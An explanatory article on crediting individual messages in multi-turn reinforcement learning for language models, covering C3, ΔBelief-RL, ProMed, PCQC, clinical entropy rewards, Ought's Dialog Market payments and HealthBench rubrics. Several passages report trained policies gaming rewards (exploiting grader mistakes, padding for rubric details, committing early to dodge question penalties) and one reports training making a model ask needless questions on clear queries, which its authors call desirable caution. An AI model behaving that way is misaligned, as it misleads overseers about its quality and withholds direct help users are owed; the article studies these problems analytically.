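This compares A with what else the helper might have written, rather than with nothing. In a test with a pair of models solving maths problems, C3 used four continuations per alternative. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 continuations, while two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. For a critic trained on the same conversations, the correlation with the reference was only 0.29. Training with C3 raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% when every message received the score of the whole run.

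The method became much less reliable in some longer chains of models. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations of the opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives similarly. The correlation was 0.64 with two models, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The main reason was that the opening message in the longest chain hardly affected the result, so there was little difference between the alternatives to rank. Length was not the only factor, since a workflow with four turns had a higher correlation (0.46) than a chain of three models (0.16).

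An exact replay has to start from the same state as the original dialogue, as the branches in multi-turn GRPO must. Chen, Sun and colleagues could ensure this because their models read only the shared text. A tenant's replies can also depend on memories, moods and letters from the landlord that aren't in the transcript, and the paper doesn't guarantee an exact replay in such cases. Some methods have a language model estimate how the dialogue would have gone, without rerunning it. Zhang recommends labelling these estimates as proxies unless someone has checked them against actual reruns.

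### Chance, the number of sets and the judge

Even a well-defined removal needs repeating, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had five models each write a solution to a problem and a sixth combine them. Removing a solution is well defined here because the five models never saw each other's work. The team measured each solution's value by how much its presence changed the sixth model's chance of being right.

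Yang and colleagues found 73 messages that gave a wrong answer but seemed to help. When they tested each again with 20 new runs, 34 passed, and the average effect was about a third of its original size. Picking out messages that happened to do well the first time had exaggerated their value. Deleting a message also shortens the input, which can itself change the result, so they replaced helpful wrong messages with neutral text of the same length. The originals raised accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with the neutral text, and by 25.5 points compared with deletion.

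In one engineering problem, all five proposed answers were wrong. One message gave its answer as 1.73 mm but contained a formula that led to the correct 7.00 mm. The final model was right in 13 of 40 runs with all five messages, in none of 20 without that message, and in 19 of 20 when a different message was removed instead. An expert who marked both messages as wrong would have missed that one helped the model and the other hurt it. The values apply only to that set of messages and that reader, so a legal explanation that helps one tenant might do nothing for another.

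Part of the noise comes from comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this by using the same random draws in the original and altered runs.

Exact Shapley values also require far more computation than leave-one-out as the dialogue grows. For n contributions, leave-one-out needs the values of only n + 1 sets, the full dialogue and one for each removal. The exact Shapley value needs the values of all 2ⁿ sets, which is 8 for three contributions and about a million for twenty. Some methods described as based on Shapley values therefore don't calculate them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses the leave-one-out difference instead because computing Shapley values is intractable, but this doesn't guarantee that the credits add up to the total.

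Every set also needs a value. SAVOIR used a language model to score the conversations, and the maths experiments used an answer key. If a lawyer took ten minutes to judge each of the 388 continuations that SAVOIR needs for 16 utterances, one conversation would take about 65 hours.

The tenant could do it for free, but the four properties don't correct for bad judgment. If the tenant values each set by how pleasant it is, adding 2 points for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, the Shapley values are also 2, 3 and 5. The reassurance, C, again gets the most credit, even though the division satisfies all four fairness properties.

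## Credit for questions that uncover information

Some cases have a known answer. If a trainer has a tenant's full file and a lawyer's conclusion about which claim applies, the trainer can check after every message how close the system is to that conclusion. An information-gain reward credits each message with the progress it brings. The tenant must supply facts, such as the date the landlord registered the deposit, but never has to judge the help.

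The policy doesn't see the answer during the dialogue, and nobody needs it after training. The expert also has less work, because a lawyer works out the answer to each training case once, in advance, and the trainer can then score any number of dialogues about it.

### Belief in the right answer

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use the model's own belief as the measure of progress. Their method is called ΔBelief-RL. If b_t is the probability that the model gives the right answer after turn t, the basic reward is

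reward for turn t = log(b_t ÷ b_{t−1}).

Suppose the helper asks about the deposit in two steps. The model initially assigns the right claim a probability of 0.1. This probability rises to 0.4 when the tenant confirms that the landlord registered the deposit, and to 0.8 when the tenant finds the date. The two questions earn log 4 = 1.39 and log 2 = 0.69. Their sum is log 8 = 2.08, the same as a single question would earn for raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, so a helper gains nothing by splitting one question into several. The reassurance (C) leaves the probability unchanged and earns 0, however much the tenant likes it.

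The reward used in training is more complicated:

reward for turn t = final result + 0.1 × max(log(b_t ÷ b_{t−1}), 0) − penalties.

The penalties are for long dialogues, repeated questions and badly formed messages. The trainer compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn in other sampled dialogues. Because the formula replaces negative changes in belief with 0, the rewards no longer add up to the total progress. If the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and then recovers, the dialogue earns reward twice for the same progress. Auzina and colleagues kept this version because it trained best. Without the cut-off, large negative rewards could outweigh the final result. Training collapsed when they raised the weight on belief from 0.1 to 0.5 or more.

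The training task was the game of 20 Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word and another language model answers them. The test used 433 words that had not appeared in training.

| Training | Success, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Success, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good games | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, then GRPO on the final result | 16.5% | 24.4% |
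| Imitation, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the last figure as 35.7%, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model more than a hundred times larger but without this training, succeeded in 14.4% of games. The larger trained model scored between 31% and 38% when other language models gave the answers, so what it had learned was not limited to one simulator's answering patterns.

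The skill also carried over to other tasks. In a murder mystery with five suspects, the two trained models beat their GRPO counterparts by 24.5 and 28.5 percentage points. In a customer-service task that involved finding the cause of a fault, the gains were 5.1 and 11.1 points. But the simulated customers were not always reliable. In one dialogue that the GRPO model failed, the customer described the same car as a Honda, a Toyota Corolla, a Honda again and then a Toyota Camry.

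All this depends on whether the model's beliefs respond sensibly to evidence. Auzina and colleagues checked this on games played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The probability of the right word tended to rise as a game went on, and it rose faster in games that ended in success. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's beliefs moved towards the answer faster. The smaller model's beliefs did not, although its success rate more than doubled, so faster learning from each answer can't fully explain the gains from training.

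In law, a model may be wrong about which facts matter. If a claim depends on the registration date but the model doesn't account for this, revealing the date won't change its probabilities, and the question that uncovered it will get no credit despite being the most important one in the dialogue.

### Weighing a patient's facts

Medical exams supply many cases with known answers, and their questions describe each patient in full. Researchers turn these questions into consultations by splitting the description into separate facts, such as a symptom or a test result. The system receives some of the facts and has to ask a simulated patient for the rest.

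Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, reward a question for the facts it brings to light. After each reply, the system writes down what it now understands about the patient, and another language model checks which facts follow from that summary. A new fact earns its weight:

information gain of a question = Σ (weights of facts newly in the summary) − Σ (weights of facts lost from it).

The weights are Shapley values, computed over facts instead of messages. The value of a set of facts is the log-probability that the model gives the right answer after reading only those facts. A fact therefore gets credit for what it contributes in combination with others. Ding and colleagues use the example of appendicitis, where a raised white blood cell count, tenderness in the lower right abdomen and pain on releasing pressure matter together. Removing one of these facts may hardly change the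 prediction if the others are also missing.

Working with facts also avoids much of the trouble with deleting messages from a dialogue. No fact in the file is a reply to another, so the trainer can remove one without leaving an answer whose question is missing. Because the weights don't depend on the order of the conversation, a question that elicits the first half of a decisive combination of facts earns its share of the reward immediately.

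ProMed turns Shapley values into weights with the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and the total equal to 1. Suppose the tenant's file contains three facts, with Shapley values of 2 for the registration date, 0 for the monthly rent and −1 for an apology from the landlord that makes the claim look weaker than it is. Their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The facts stay in the same order, but a question that draws out the misleading apology still earns a small reward.

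The method then combines these gains with the result. Each question receives

reward of a question = β × its information gain + λ_q × its share of the total gain × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0),

and the final answer receives a separate reward, λ_a, if it is right. With β = 1 and λ_q = λ_a = 0.5, suppose the helper asks about the date and the rent and then names the right claim. The date question earns 0.84 + 0.44 = 1.28, the rent question earns 0.11 + 0.06 = 0.17, and the answer earns 0.5. If the helper names the wrong claim, the questions keep 0.84 and 0.11 and the answer gets nothing. A good question therefore keeps most of its credit even if the helper wastes the tenant's reply, which was not the case under GRPO.

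Before using this reward, Ding and colleagues searched many possible consultations for ones with high information gain and a correct answer, then trained the models to imitate them. The GRPO baseline in the table started from the same imitation stage. MedQA consists of exam questions in English, and CMB consists of exam questions in Chinese.

| Model | Test | Answering without asking | GRPO | ProMed |
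|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MedQA | 36.3% | 37.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | CMB | 19.3% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MedQA | 27.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CMB | 43.1% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | 48.3% | 54.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CMB | 44.1% | 51.4% | 59.3% |

ProMed is ahead in every comparison, but the paper reports an uncertainty of more than one percentage point for each score, so only the gains of 5.4 and 7.9 points on CMB are clearly large. The Shapley weights account for little of the improvement. Counting all facts equally when training the largest model on MedQA lowered its accuracy on that benchmark from 55.6% to 54.6%, and on CMB, which it had not trained on, from 45.5% to 42.7%. Leaving out the imitation stage lowered MedQA accuracy much further, to 35.6%.

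The exam lists possible answers, which makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic. A tenant likewise wouldn't have a list of possible claims that included the right one. One version of the largest model answered 57.5% of MedQA questions correctly when it could choose from the listed options, but only 25.4% without them. An untrained model scored 40.1% and 20.4%, so training added 17.4 percentage points with the options and 5 without them.

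Rewarding questions can also make a model ask too many. In a test with ambiguous and clear general questions about a text, training raised the model's rate of choosing the right action on the ambiguous ones from 60.2% to 79.5%. On the clear ones, which it should have answered directly, the rate fell from 48.1% to 34.3%. Ding and colleagues call this caution desirable in high-stakes fields. The information reward may not have caused the drop, since the model trained with GRPO did slightly worse on clear questions, at 30.9%.

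### Learning from questions that nobody asked

A consultation shows what the question asked at each point uncovered, but not what other questions would have uncovered. Continuing the dialogue from every alternative quickly takes too much computation, as with multi-turn GRPO. *PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation. The case file already holds the patient's facts, so a simulated patient can answer several alternative questions, and the trainer can score each answer without playing out the rest of the consultation.

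At each point where the system asks something, the method

1. samples four candidate messages from the policy;
2. has a simulated patient answer each question from the case file;
3. shows each question and answer, along with the dialogue so far, to a separate language model, which gives a probability to every possible diagnosis;
4. compares the probabilities of the correct one.

If u_i is the probability of the correct diagnosis after question i, then

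credit of question i = (u_i − mean of the four) ÷ standard deviation of the four.

Only the first candidate question becomes part of the consultation, but the trainer applies the credit to all of them. The scorer, a second language model, stays frozen, so the policy can't raise its reward by altering how evidence changes the scorer's output. In ΔBelief-RL, by contrast, the model being trained supplies both the questions and the belief.

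Suppose the policy considers asking the tenant about the registration date, the rent, the length of the tenancy or how the dispute has made them feel. The answer about the date gives the right claim a probability of 0.7, and each of the other answers leaves it at 0.3. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2 (with a divisor of three rather than four, as in the paper), so the date question gets +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. Even if the helper asked about the rent, training makes the question about the date more likely.

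The comparison can reward a question even when no candidate is any good. If the probabilities are 0.304 for one question and 0.300 for the other three, the credits are again +1.5 and −0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. The method sets the credits to zero only when the standard deviation is below 0.0001.

Li, Wan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by combining this credit with GRPO on the final diagnosis. They compared this method with GRPO alone and with ATPO, which explores a tree of possible consultations and expands the branches that look most useful. The table shows averages over three training runs.

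| Test | Cases | GRPO | ATPO | PCQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,268 | 56.28% | 56.70% | 62.54% |
| MedicalExam | 150 | 61.56% | 61.11% | 61.78% |
| MedMCQA | 536 | 49.19% | 50.12% | 54.48% |
| iCRAFT-MD | 139 | 67.87% | 67.63% | 73.62% |
| Mean accuracy | | 58.72% | 58.89% | 63.10% |
| Mean inquiry turns | | 2.25 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

PCQC was more accurate than GRPO on average and used 33.1% fewer inquiry turns. It needed about the same computing time because it sampled only four full consultations per case, while GRPO sampled 32. On MedicalExam, however, PCQC made almost no difference. The team chose which version of the model to report by its results on MedQA, so the MedQA score may be slightly inflated. In a case-by-case comparison of one PCQC run with one GRPO run, the improvement was statistically clear only on MedQA. The other three tests are smaller, and the 95% confidence interval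 for each included zero.

Further experiments suggest where the gain came from. With four consultations per case and no credit for questions, average accuracy on the first three tests was 49.4%. Crediting only the questions the system asked raised it to 54.2%, and full PCQC reached 59.6%. That last step changed two things at once, because the simpler version also compared questions across patients. In a cleaner comparison, the team calculated credits from all four candidates but trained the system only on the one it had asked. Average accuracy on all four tests was 60.0%, compared with 63.0% when the training included the other candidates. Each figure comes from a single run.

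Li, Wan and colleagues also tested whether a question's immediate score predicted whether the eventual diagnosis would be correct. They took the opening of 128 cases, sampled four questions for each, and continued the consultation eight times from every question. The highest-scoring question led to the right diagnosis in 65.1% of continuations, compared with 60.9% for a question chosen at random. The immediate score is therefore useful, but it may still be too low for a question that helps only through a later one.

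### What the simulated patients leave out

In PCQC, a language model plays the patient. It is told to use only facts from the case file, not to interpret them, and to reply that the patient cannot answer if no fact fits the question. It doesn't always follow these instructions. When the researchers reviewed the 512 answers from the 128 cases, they accepted only 395 as supported by the file, limited to what the question asked for, and free of hints about the diagnosis. When they excluded the other 117, the highest-scoring questions still did 3.5 percentage points better than random ones.

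Some good questions would look useless even if the simulated patient followed its instructions perfectly. If a doctor asks about recent travel and the exam's author never mentioned travel, the answer adds nothing, so the question gets no credit, or negative credit when compared with a better question. The policy therefore learns which facts exam authors tend to include. ProMed may show the same effect. When Ding and colleagues made their trained model follow a standard order for medical interviews, its accuracy on CMB fell from 59.3% to 52.8%. They conclude that fixed protocols are too rigid, but a full medical history is useful partly because it uncovers unexpected facts, which exam cases rarely contain.

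ProMed's results held up with different simulated patients. Accuracy on MedQA stayed between 55.6% and 57.2% when four different language models played the patient, and reached 58.2% when the patients had varied personalities. These variations changed how the patients talked, but they all still had an accurate file to draw on. Real people can get facts wrong, as when a tenant misreads the date on a letter or confuses the deposit with the first month's rent. They also often leave out symptoms that matter, as the trial by Bean and colleagues found. Neither the PCQC team nor Ding and colleagues tested their systems in consultations with real patients.

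### When to stop asking

PCQC compares questions with one another, so its credit gives no direct guidance on whether to ask another question or answer now. That decision depends mostly on the reward for the final diagnosis. A shorter consultation may be more efficient, or it may have ended too soon, and accuracy on exam questions can't fully show which.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built three small artificial tasks in which the difference can be measured: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing acute chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the dose of a blood thinner. Each patient has a hidden condition and a set of findings, each present or absent. The system can ask about one finding at a time, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, or commit to an action. Because the researchers set all the probabilities and values, they could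 calculate the best possible policy exactly, including when it should stop asking.

They measured information by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −Σ p × log p,

where the sum runs over the possible conditions. It is 0.69 when two conditions are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The training reward for a dialogue is

value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × (entropy at the start − entropy at the end).

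Each question has its own reduction in entropy, but the trainer adds these reductions together and gives GRPO only the total. The information term therefore favours dialogues that end with less uncertainty but does not distinguish the questions that reduced it, although the paper describes this as credit for individual questions.

Rewarding a drop in entropy can also credit a question that lowers belief in the right answer. If two conditions start out equally likely and a misleading finding moves the probability of the true one to 0.1, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 and the question earns credit. ΔBelief would give the same question log(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −1.61 before the cut-off. The entropy reward needs no answer key for the individual patient, but it needs a correct model of how findings relate to conditions, which the researchers had only because they had invented both.

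For acute pain, the best policy asks 3.9 questions on average. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter medical model did on 60 new cases. An attempt is near-optimal if its reward came within 0.03 of the best policy's. The last column gives the share of moderately severe cases in which at least one of 12 attempts was near-optimal.

| Training | Average value | Questions | Moderate cases with a near-optimal attempt |
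|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| GRPO, final result only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| GRPO with information credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |

Training on the final result raised the average value but made the system, which already asked too few questions, ask even fewer. In one emergency, the best policy checks four findings and starts urgent treatment, for a reward of 0.83. In half of its attempts, the policy trained on results alone asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17. Committing this early can raise the average reward because an intermediate action is acceptable for most patients and each skipped question avoids a 0.03 penalty.

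Information credit reduced the problem but did not solve it, because the system still asked little more than half as many questions as the best policy. Each of the two average values comes from three training runs, and the results of those runs overlap. The improvement on moderate cases is better supported because there were 35 such cases.

Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the evidence on emergencies is very thin. With results-only training, one run in three lost the ability to handle a case that the untrained model sometimes got right, and no run with information credit did. Murphy and Saenz treat this as an illustration. They also tried training the system to gather information and choose an action in separate phases. Midway through training, this version could handle both emergencies, but by the end it could handle only one and was asking 5.0 questions per case.

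Choosing the dose of a blood thinner shows what happens when the weight on information changes. Here the best policy asks about 2.8 questions.

| Weight λ | Average questions | Dialogues with one question | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

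A useful question in this task reduces entropy by about 0.33. At λ = 0.1, the reward for that reduction is 0.033, slightly more than the 0.03 penalty for asking. At λ = 0.2, the reward is 0.066, so the system gains by asking even when the answer doesn't affect the dose, and it asks too many questions. These results come from single training runs, but the arithmetic supports them.

Murphy and Saenz call 0.1 the best-calibrated setting because the average number of questions is close to the optimum. But if 62% of dialogues contained one question, the rest must have averaged more than five, so the policy was mixing dialogues that were too short with ones that were too long. The policy's average value was also lower than without any information credit.

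For repeat prescriptions, the researchers first trained the model to imitate careful reviews, but this did not protect the system either. The model asked 2.8 questions per case after this first stage. Further training cut that to 1.3 when only the final result was rewarded and 1.6 with information credit. The average value rose from 0.318 to 0.431 and 0.415, respectively, but on the seven high-risk cases it fell from 0.195 to 0.032 and 0.043.

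Crediting these questions is difficult partly because an answer can be informative without being useful. In the earlier example of the tenant's deadline, checking the date raised the average value from 2 to 5, so the question is worth 3. Now suppose that insurance covers the fees, so a late claim costs nothing. The tenant should then claim whatever the date is, so asking about it is worth 0. Half of all claims are too late in both cases, so the answer removes the same uncertainty and earns the same entropy credit of 0.69.

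Murphy and Saenz acknowledge this and suggest rewarding a question for the chance that its answer changes which action is best, or for how much it reduces the expected loss from a wrong decision. Either reward would suit the tenant's case better, but the trainer would need to know how much each outcome is worth to the tenant as well as how likely it is.

### Questions without a right answer

The question about the deposit (A) suits these methods well because it has a factual answer, the tenant can look it up, and the answer changes which claim is right. The other two contributions fit less well.

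The explanation of the claim (B) doesn't elicit any information. ProMed and PCQC check the system's conclusion against an answer key, which works for a multiple-choice diagnosis. But an explanation can match the key by naming the right claim and still omit the deadline or be too vague to act on. ΔBelief could give B some credit if reading the explanation made the model more confident in the right claim, but that would measure the change in the model's confidence rather than how well B helped the tenant.

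The reassurance (C) earns no information credit, which is correct here because C was empty. But a different tenant might be too frightened to open the landlord's letters, and a few calm sentences could persuade them to look for the date. Those sentences would also earn no information credit because they convey no facts, and all the credit for the date would go to the next question.

A more basic problem is that the right answer to a choice between two goods can depend on what the person wants. Suppose the trainer enters "bring the claim" as the right answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8. The helper then asks whether the tenant hopes to stay in the flat on good terms with the landlord. The tenant says yes, and the probability falls to 0.4. ΔBelief would score the question at −0.69, or 0 with the cut-off, although the question may have saved the tenant from a serious mistake.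 Entering "don't bring the claim" instead would make the score positive for this tenant, but it would produce the wrong scores for a tenant who is moving out anyway and wants the money.

Auzina and colleagues note that measuring belief against a single reference may narrow what a model says when several solutions are viable. They add that nobody yet knows how well such probabilities work in more subjective tasks. A trainer could add each tenant's aims to the hidden file, so that clarifying them would also earn credit, but somebody would still have to decide which action best serves those aims. Murphy and Saenz likewise expect that communication, shared decisions and trade-offs that depend on a patient's preferences will often require human judgement. They would reserve automatic checks for matters such as dose calculations and drug interactions.

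## Judging a few contributions in depth and predicting the rest

Ought planned to limit the expert judgement needed by judging only a few contributions in depth and predicting the value of the rest. It called each careful judgement a deep evaluation, and the market built on this idea a Dialog Market.

### How a Dialog Market would work

Stuhlmüller pictures the workspace, the shared notes behind the conversation, as an outline that starts empty. People and programs add, change, move or delete notes. A note addressed to the asker is sent as a message, and the asker's reply appears beneath it. In the tenant's case, one helper might send the question about the deposit while another lists the claims that depend on the date and a program looks up the deadline.

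Stuhlmüller had two reasons for this arrangement. First, someone who can do one step of the reasoning but couldn't write the whole reply can still help. Second, the workspace produces better training data because it records each step, including the checking behind a lawyer's reply, which a transcript leaves out. A model can learn from these steps to predict the next edit, or to wait until somebody else has changed something.

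Askers chat through an app. Helpers, who may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, browse the open dialogues and earn part of the pledged money by making useful edits. Programmers can earn money the same way by writing bots. A bot that predicts its reward before acting can stay out of dialogues where it would probably do harm.

Ought called this a long-term project, and its account describes a plan but includes no trial of a complete Dialog Market. The evidence for and against it comes from analyzing the payment rules and from experiments on similar parts of other systems.

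### Paying by lottery

The simplest payment rule evaluates each contribution with a small probability ε. If the evaluator decides that the contribution is worth r, the market pays

r ÷ ε if it evaluated the contribution, and 0 otherwise.

The average payment is ε × (r ÷ ε) = r, so every contributor earns the right amount on average, however rarely anyone evaluates. The drawback is the spread:

standard deviation = r × √((1 − ε) ÷ ε).

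With ε = 0.05 and r = 2, a contributor receives 40 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 8.7. Over 100 such contributions, the average payment still has a standard deviation of 0.87.

The rule makes small contributions affordable to judge. In Ought's Wikipedia example, $100 has to cover about 500 edits. If a careful evaluation cost $5, evaluating every edit would cost $2,500. With ε = 0.01, the market would evaluate five edits on average, for $25, and an edit worth 20 cents would have a 1% chance of earning $20. Ought admits that real people dislike this much risk, but values the lottery as proof that incentives can be correct without judging every contribution. The remaining problem is to reduce the variance without adding much bias.

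A trainer could use the same lottery for rewards. If the reward directly sets the weight on each message, the lottery adds noise to the update without changing its expected value. GRPO would need a different version because it divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which the lottery inflates.

### Adding a prediction

Ought's next step is to train a model on the evaluated contributions and use it to predict the rewards for the rest. The market then pays the actual reward r for evaluated contributions and the predicted reward f for the others. This removes most of the variance, but any error in f carries over into the payments. If 5% of contributions are evaluated, f = 1.5 and r = 2, the average payment is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.525, and the contributor stays underpaid however many contributions they make.

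Ought's article does not go further, but a small addition to its rule removes the bias. The market always pays f, and when it evaluates a contribution it adds (r − f) ÷ ε. The average is f + ε × (r − f) ÷ ε = r, whatever the prediction was, and

standard deviation = |r − f| × √((1 − ε) ÷ ε).

The spread now depends on the error in the prediction instead of the full reward.

| Rule | Paid if evaluated | Paid if not | Mean | Standard deviation |
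|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 0 | 2 | 8.7 |
| Ought's prediction | 2 | 1.5 | 1.525 | 0.1 |
| Prediction with correction | 11.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |

To get the standard deviation down to 2.2 with the lottery alone, the market would have to evaluate 46% of contributions instead of 5%.

The correction requires the market to fix f before the evaluation and to choose at random which contributions to evaluate. It also produces negative payments. Suppose the model predicts 1.5 for the reassurance (C), which is worth 0. Whoever wrote C receives 1.5 nineteen times in twenty and owes 28.5 if C is evaluated, for an average of 0. A training algorithm can use negative rewards, but a human helper would have to leave a deposit. With ε = 0.05, a helper whose contribution is evaluated owes money whenever the prediction is more than about 5% too high. If the market waived these debts, C would earn 1.43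 on average despite being worth 0.

Ought also suggests predicting a range of possible rewards instead of one number. The market pays the expected value when the range is narrow and gathers more information when it is wide. This directs evaluators to the uncertain cases, but nobody would check the predictions that the model makes confidently and gets wrong. Every contribution therefore needs at least a small chance of evaluation, and the correction has to divide by that contribution's chance of being evaluated.

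### What predicts value, and how contributors exploit it

The model can base its predictions on a contribution's text, other participants' likes and ratings, and the author's identity and past rewards. Ought expected the predictions to rely mostly on information about the author at first, since text is harder to interpret. It would also pay participants for likes or guesses that improved the predictions.

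Once people are paid for a feature that usually accompanies quality, they will produce the feature without the quality. Ought gives the example of a discussion site where long comments tend to get the best ratings. If the site started paying for length, it would soon fill up with long, poor comments.

Unlike Ought's own rule, the correction offers some protection against padding. Suppose a helper pads an explanation worth 2, which raises the prediction from 1.5 to 3. Under Ought's rule, the average payment rises from 1.525 to 2.95. With the correction, it stays at 2, because the helper owes 17 whenever an evaluator judges the explanation. If the market waives that debt, padding raises the average to 2.85. The correction does not protect against padding that also impresses the evaluator.

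An experiment on Google Answers suggests that paying more can get longer answers more easily than better ones. On the site, which ran from 2002 to 2006, askers posted a question with a price, and researchers approved by Google answered it. For *Knowledge Market Design* (2008), Chen, Ho and Kim posted 100 questions that people had sent to an online library. They offered $20, $30, $20 with a promised $10 tip, or $20 with a $10 tip if the answer was good. They got 75 usable answers and added 125 from the site's archive. Eight trained raters scored each answer without knowing its price.

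Across all 200 answers, each extra dollar was associated with about 13 more words but no improvement in quality. The link between price and length comes mainly from the archive, where askers had chosen their own prices. In the 75 experimental answers, price had no clear effect on length or quality, and neither kind of tip improved quality. With only about 20 answers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

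In a similar experiment, Harper and colleagues found that higher prices did bring better answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that Harper's raters, who had no training in information science, judged effort more than quality. Those raters also scored other users' unpaid comments together with the paid answer.

The researcher's reputation predicted the quality of an answer better than the price did. Researchers whom past customers had rated highly gave better answers, both in the experiment and across the whole sample. This fits Ought's expectation about author information, though it doesn't show whether those researchers were protecting their reputation or were more capable. A market that relied on reputation would also have little information about a good lawyer who had just joined.

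The Google Answers experiment tests only part of Ought's plan. Most of the money was promised in advance, while in a Dialog Market the reward would be set after the contribution is judged. The conditional tip was the closest to this, because the research team paid it only for answers they thought deserved at least four stars out of five. The library had turned away legal and medical questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about fields where the asker can't recognise a good answer.

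### Asking what a contribution was worth

Everything so far assumes that a deep evaluation finds the right r. Ought doubts that a payer can simply name a figure, even with plenty of time to think. It proposes asking several easier questions and inferring the reward from the answers:

- How helpful were the contributions as a whole?
- Which helped most, and which least?
- Was this one more helpful than that one?
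- How much worse off would you be without it?
- Which larger group does it belong to, and how helpful was that group?

A statistical model would then combine the answers, including any that conflict, and the payer could say whether the resulting figure seemed too high or too low.

Suppose a fully informed tenant says that the whole dialogue was worth 10 and that C made no difference to anything. Without the question about the deposit (A), the tenant would have been 8 worse off, and without the explanation (B), 10 worse off. B alone must therefore have been worth 10 − 8 = 2, and A alone 10 − 10 = 0. These are enough to calculate the Shapley values:

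credit for A = (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4, and credit for B = (2 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6.

Four answers thus replace valuing all eight possible sets of contributions. But the model has to treat the "worse off" answers as leave-one-out credits, not as the rewards themselves.

Easier questions don't supply missing knowledge, so the actual tenant's answers would probably still give C a high reward.

Evaluators also need to see a contribution in context, so Ought suggests showing them the earlier and later edits. It also suggests asking contributors to combine small edits into meaningful units and explain any whose purpose isn't obvious. An evaluation made right after A, before B uses the tenant's answer, would still come too early, which is one reason some markets let later information change the price of earlier information.

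Ought proposes evaluating a contribution in depth by starting another dialogue with the question "How much should we pay for this contribution?" This dialogue would have its own workspace, helpers and rewards. To evaluate B, one lawyer might confirm that the claim exists, another might point out the deadline, and a third helper might ask the tenant whether they hope to stay in the flat. The finished dialogue would also help train the model that predicts rewards.

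Since the helpers in the second dialogue also earn rewards, some of their contributions need evaluating in a third, and so on. The number of evaluation dialogues depends on the number of contributions per dialogue multiplied by ε. If every dialogue has 20 contributions and ε = 0.02, each dialogue leads directly to 0.4 more on average, and the total comes to about two evaluation dialogues for every three original ones. With ε = 0.05, each dialogue leads directly to one more on average, and the expected total has no limit. A market would therefore have to evaluate more rarely at the deeper levels or stop at some point and trust somebody's verdict.

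### Physicians' rubrics

In medicine, OpenAI has found a way to reuse expert verdicts. HealthBench, which it released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians and gave it 48,562 different criteria for grading the replies. Each conversation has its own rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. The score of a reply is

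sum of the weights of all criteria it meets ÷ sum of the positive weights.

A lawyer could write a rubric for the tenant's opening message.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks whether and when the landlord registered the deposit | +5 |
| Explains a claim that could apply | +4 |
| Mentions the deadline | +3 |
| Promises that the tenant will win | −4 |

A reply that only asks about the deposit scores 5 ÷ 12 = 42%. A reply that explains the claim and promises victory scores (4 − 4) ÷ 12 = 0. The lawyer writes the rubric once, and a language model can apply it to thousands of replies. This takes much less expert time per reply than Ought's scheme, where an expert looks at one contribution at a time.

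The language model has to apply the criteria as a physician would. HealthBench used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but if physicians often disagree, matching their rate of agreement doesn't make its verdicts reliable. A grader can also match the average physician while making mistakes that a policy in training learns to exploit.

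*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, is a benchmark of 525 conversations between physicians and a chatbot. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. Hicks and colleagues chose the conversations from 15,079 candidates, favouring those that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. In about a third of the chosen conversations, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail.

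Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7%, while the best system, a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians, scored 59.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI both built the test and ran its own models on it. The physicians may have scored low because they missed things that matter, or because the rubrics reward details that a good specialist would leave out. A trainer who uses the rubrics as rewards needs to know which it is, because in the second case the policy learns to include the unnecessary details.

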